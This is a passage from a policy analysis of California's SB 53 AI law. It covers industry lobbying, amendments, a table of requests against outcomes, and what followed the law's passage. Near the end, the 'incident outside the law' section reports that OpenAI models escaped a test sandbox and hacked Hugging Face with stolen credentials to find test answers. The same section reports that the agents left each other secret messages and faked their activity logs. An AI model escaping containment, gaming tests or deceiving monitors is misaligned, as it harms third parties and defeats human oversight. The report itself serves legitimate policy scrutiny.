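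That condition gives the associations' concern some weight, since the office would hold valuable information. But the bill required the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and it exempted the summaries from public records requests. A developer could also propose a different reasonable schedule, which the associations did not mention. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff gave a strong reason for having the summaries: the most serious risks may appear before a model is released, when there is no public transparency report yet.

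The associations also wanted developers to be able to leave out confidential information without justifying each redaction. Readers would then be unable to tell whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. The bill required developers to describe what they had removed and why, but only as far as they could without revealing the secret.

### Whistleblowers

The associations' opposition to the whistleblower provisions grew over the summer. In July the coalition mainly complained that the provisions could be abused and that the bill defined contractors as employees. It suggested covering both groups under a new term, "covered person," which would have kept contractors protected. The September version no longer covered contractors, but the associations now objected to having a separate rule for the AI industry at all. They argued that existing law was robust and that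 tying protection to illegal acts gave everyone a clear standard.

The Working Group saw that clear line as the gap in protection. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. This may be dangerous without breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. The September letter did not address this point.

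The associations also called the bill's standard of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety inherently subjective. Yet a few sentences earlier, they had cited federal protection for reports of "substantial and specific dangers" as evidence that existing law was good enough. Their argument was stronger for research, where experts may reasonably disagree about what counts as a risk. But the protections covered only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are better placed than most to judge.

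### Penalties, deadlines and a right to cure

The associations described the bill's penalty as a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error, but $1 million was the maximum for each violation, and the amount depended on severity. For the smallest company that could face it, the maximum was about 0.2% of annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation. The associations still had some reason to complain, because the July committee amendments had capped the penalty at $10,000 for unknowing violations that endangered nobody, and the September version dropped that cap.

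On incident reports, the associations repeated almost word for word what they had said in July, that 15 days might be reasonable but the facts might not all be known by then. By September the bill had dealt with most of this concern. The first report had to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use, and the developer could amend it later. The RAISE Act allowed only 72 hours for reporting. The Business Software Alliance raised the harder question of whether the deadline runs from when a company suspects an incident or from when it confirms one.

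In both letters, the associations asked for a right to cure of at least 60 days, so that enforcement would focus "on compliance and not punishment". They also wanted the state to pursue only material failures. The July amendments had included a 30-day right to cure, but only for a company's first violation of the least serious kind, such as publishing a document late. The associations asked for at least twice as long and did not limit the request to minor violations. Applied to all violations, the longer period would have weakened the 15-day reporting deadline, because a company could have missed it, waited for a notice from the Attorney General and still avoided a penalty by reporting within the next 60 days. A right to cure also cannot undo the release of a model in breach of the developer's own safety framework, though it makes sense for a late document. The associations did not cite the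 Working Group in support of this request in either letter.

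## What changed in SB 53, and what has happened to the law since

By the time the three associations sent their September letter, SB 53 already contained most of the changes that suited them. They got none of the further changes they requested in that letter.

### The August and September amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee decides behind closed doors which bills go forward. It released SB 53 on 29 August with amendments that weakened it, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation. A second round on 5 September made dozens of additions and deletions. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then listed how the bill had narrowed since July, "to address opposition concerns". The main cuts were:

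- The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- The revenue threshold for a large frontier developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Risk assessments of models that developers used internally became confidential instead of public.
- Cities and counties could no longer make their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

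The $500 million threshold almost certainly dates from the August round, because it was in the 2 September version. The San Francisco Public Press compared the drafts and traced the whistleblower cuts to 5 September. The other four changes were in the text by that date, but it is unclear which round introduced them.

Another cut on 5 September, which attracted less attention, limited when developers had to report the theft of a model's weights or unauthorised changes to them. The July text required a report if the incident could create safety risks. The new text required one only if someone died or was injured as a result. If a foreign government stole a developer's most capable model and no one was hurt, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone with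 full control of stolen weights could train away the model's safeguards.

At least one change made the bill stricter. An amendment on 5 September lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had told Wiener at a hearing that 100 seemed like a lot.

### What the coalition asked for and what it got

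The table compares these changes with the requests in the July and September letters. The results come from the signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). "None quoted" means that committee staff quoted no such request from the letters.

| Subject | Request | Outcome in the law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | None quoted | Dropped by 5 September | No recorded request |
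| Revenue threshold | Judge models by risk, not developer size (both letters) | Raised to $500 million in August | Contrary to the request |
| Penalties | Proportionate penalties, for material failures only (September) | Maximum cut to $1 million by 5 September; no limit to material failures | Refused, after an earlier cut |
| Contractors | Cover them under a separate term (July) | Removed on 5 September | Went beyond the request |
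| Whistleblower rules for AI | Rely on existing law (September) | Separate rules kept | Refused |
| Internal-use assessments | Drop quarterly reports; protect the information (September) | Confidential summaries, quarterly or on another reasonable schedule | Partly granted, before the letter |
| Local rules | None quoted | Pre-empted by 5 September | No recorded request |
| Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer" | Limit it (July) | Removed; the Department of Technology advises the legislature | Granted |
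| Overlapping definitions | Clarify them (July) | "Dangerous capability" folded into "catastrophic risk" | Granted |
| Marginal risk | Count only risk beyond earlier technology (July) | Excludes information available elsewhere in similar form | Partly granted |
| Published safety protocols | Less detail (July) | Simpler "frontier AI framework" | Partly granted |
| Model cards | Accept them as transparency reports (July) | Accepted if they contain the required information | Granted |
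| Misleading statements | Ban only intentional or reckless ones (July) | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | Partly granted |
| 15-day incident reports | More flexibility (both letters) | Deadline kept; developers may amend reports | Partly granted, before the September letter |
| Right to cure | At least 60 days (both letters) | None | Refused |
| Models that others modify | End the original developer's duties (September) | No such exemption | Refused |
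| Redactions | No need to justify them (September) | Justification required where possible | Refused |

The text did not change after 5 September. Senate staff dated the Assembly's amendments to that day in their analysis for the final vote (California Legislature (2025)), and the signed law matches the privacy committee's description of the 5 September version on every point in the table. The associations wrote their second letter after those amendments, so any influence they had on the wording came earlier, through the July letter or in private.

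The July version of SB 53 gave developers 30 days to fix minor first violations, but the final law includes no right to cure. It kept the 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, and it also requires developers to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also leaves open the associations' question about modified models. The computing power a developer uses to fine-tune an existing model counts toward the 10^26 threshold, which helps determine whether the modified model is a frontier model. But the law does not specify when the original developer's duties end.

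The higher revenue threshold moved the bill further from what the coalition wanted. It may have made little practical difference at first, since the San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies that met both the revenue and computing thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The amendments also set basic reporting duties for frontier developers below the revenue threshold, a small step in the coalition's direction. The legislature acknowledged the coalition's point in the law's findings, writing that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

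### Who was behind the changes

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. So TechNet had direct access to the bill's author, but its requests in those discussions are not public.

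In an interview on 17 September, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked his staff to explain the amendments and say who had worked on individual edits, a spokesperson said the office could not answer.

The San Francisco Public Press also asked the legislature for records of who had shaped the bill. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. It released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows the legislature to withhold such records but does not require it to.

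The committee staff's phrase "to address opposition concerns" is good evidence that opponents mattered, but not of which ones did. The staff's list includes the raised revenue threshold, although the coalition had objected to any test of developer size. Either other opponents wanted that change, or the coalition's members asked for different things in private than in their letters.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, said individual AI companies had also pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm that could come from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. The coalition had raised a similar concern in July, warning that employees could abuse the whistleblower provisions. Gandhi partly defended the narrower version, saying the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously.

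OpenAI wrote to Newsom that a company complying with federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules. The final law partly does this by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least roughly as strict as California's. The coalition had also brought up national and international benchmarks in July, so the provision cannot be credited to OpenAI or the coalition alone.

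Newsom had the most leverage, because he had vetoed SB 1047 and could veto this bill too. Wiener later told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which quoted him, also reported that the bill was softened to overcome industry pushback. Both accounts can be true, since the governor's office may have been passing on what the industry had told it. The public record doesn't show how much of the softening was due to the governor and how much to the industry.

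Some of the bill's early supporters were unhappy with the result. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower protection "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said the protection now covered only certain people in certain parts of a company and certain threats. Wiener described the bill at the 11 September hearing as "very light touch". He argued that safety rules also served innovation, because a serious accident would provoke a much harsher response.

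SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt. The San Francisco Public Press overstated the law's limits when it reported that employees who raise concerns before harm occurs are not protected. However, few employees qualify, and the danger has to be enormous unless the employee is reporting a violation of SB 53 itself.

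### The signing and its aftermath

The Assembly passed SB 53 57–7 on 12 September, and the Senate gave final approval 29–8 the next day. When Newsom signed it on 29 September, he said California was protecting its residents "while pressing the federal government to act on national standards". TechNet does not appear to have commented publicly on the signing. Its last recorded position was still "oppose unless amended".

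Within months, companies were citing SB 53 as a model for other states. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political committee partly funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to align the RAISE Act with SB 53. City & State New York, as cited by the San Francisco Public Press, reported that Hochul then proposed replacing the whole bill with language almost word for word from SB 53. The sponsors resisted and kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability, and Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

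President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws. SB 53 still took effect on 1 January 2026. A month later, Wiener thought it was too early to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. He said audits could return under California's next governor.

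### An incident outside the law

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside. They then moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, apparently to find the answers to the test.

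OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, meaning death, injury or a catastrophe.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED reported that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity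 logs, so the incident at least arguably falls in the fourth category. The state could still have concluded that the incident did not show enough added catastrophic risk, but Snow's quoted remarks do not explain its reasoning.

It is unclear whether the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered the attack. The most easily traced cut on 5 September concerned theft of a developer's own weights or tampering with them, and this attack involved neither. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the earlier bill would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits. Outside investigators examined the attack only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

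Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack.

### OpenAI's request and the end of the 2026 session

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, becoming the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

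This would address attacks like the one on Hugging Face but would do little about a model that escaped and caused other kinds of damage. The reported request did not include restoring independent audits or protection for contractors. TechNet, which announced OpenAI as a member in 2024, has no known public position on the request or on any other change to SB 53 in 2026.

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, which left little time for a bill. No amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed. Legislators did pass two bills on independent AI audits, AB 1405 and SB 813, and SB 813 cleared the Assembly by 67–6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported by mid-September that Newsom had signed the audit legislation.

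The two laws create a state-recognised framework for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. They set up certification for auditors, with a registry due to be fully running by January 2029, but do not yet require an audit of any model, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. They therefore do not restore the audits dropped from SB 53.

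In response to criticism of the law, Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but its review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which kept the Hugging Face attack outside the law.
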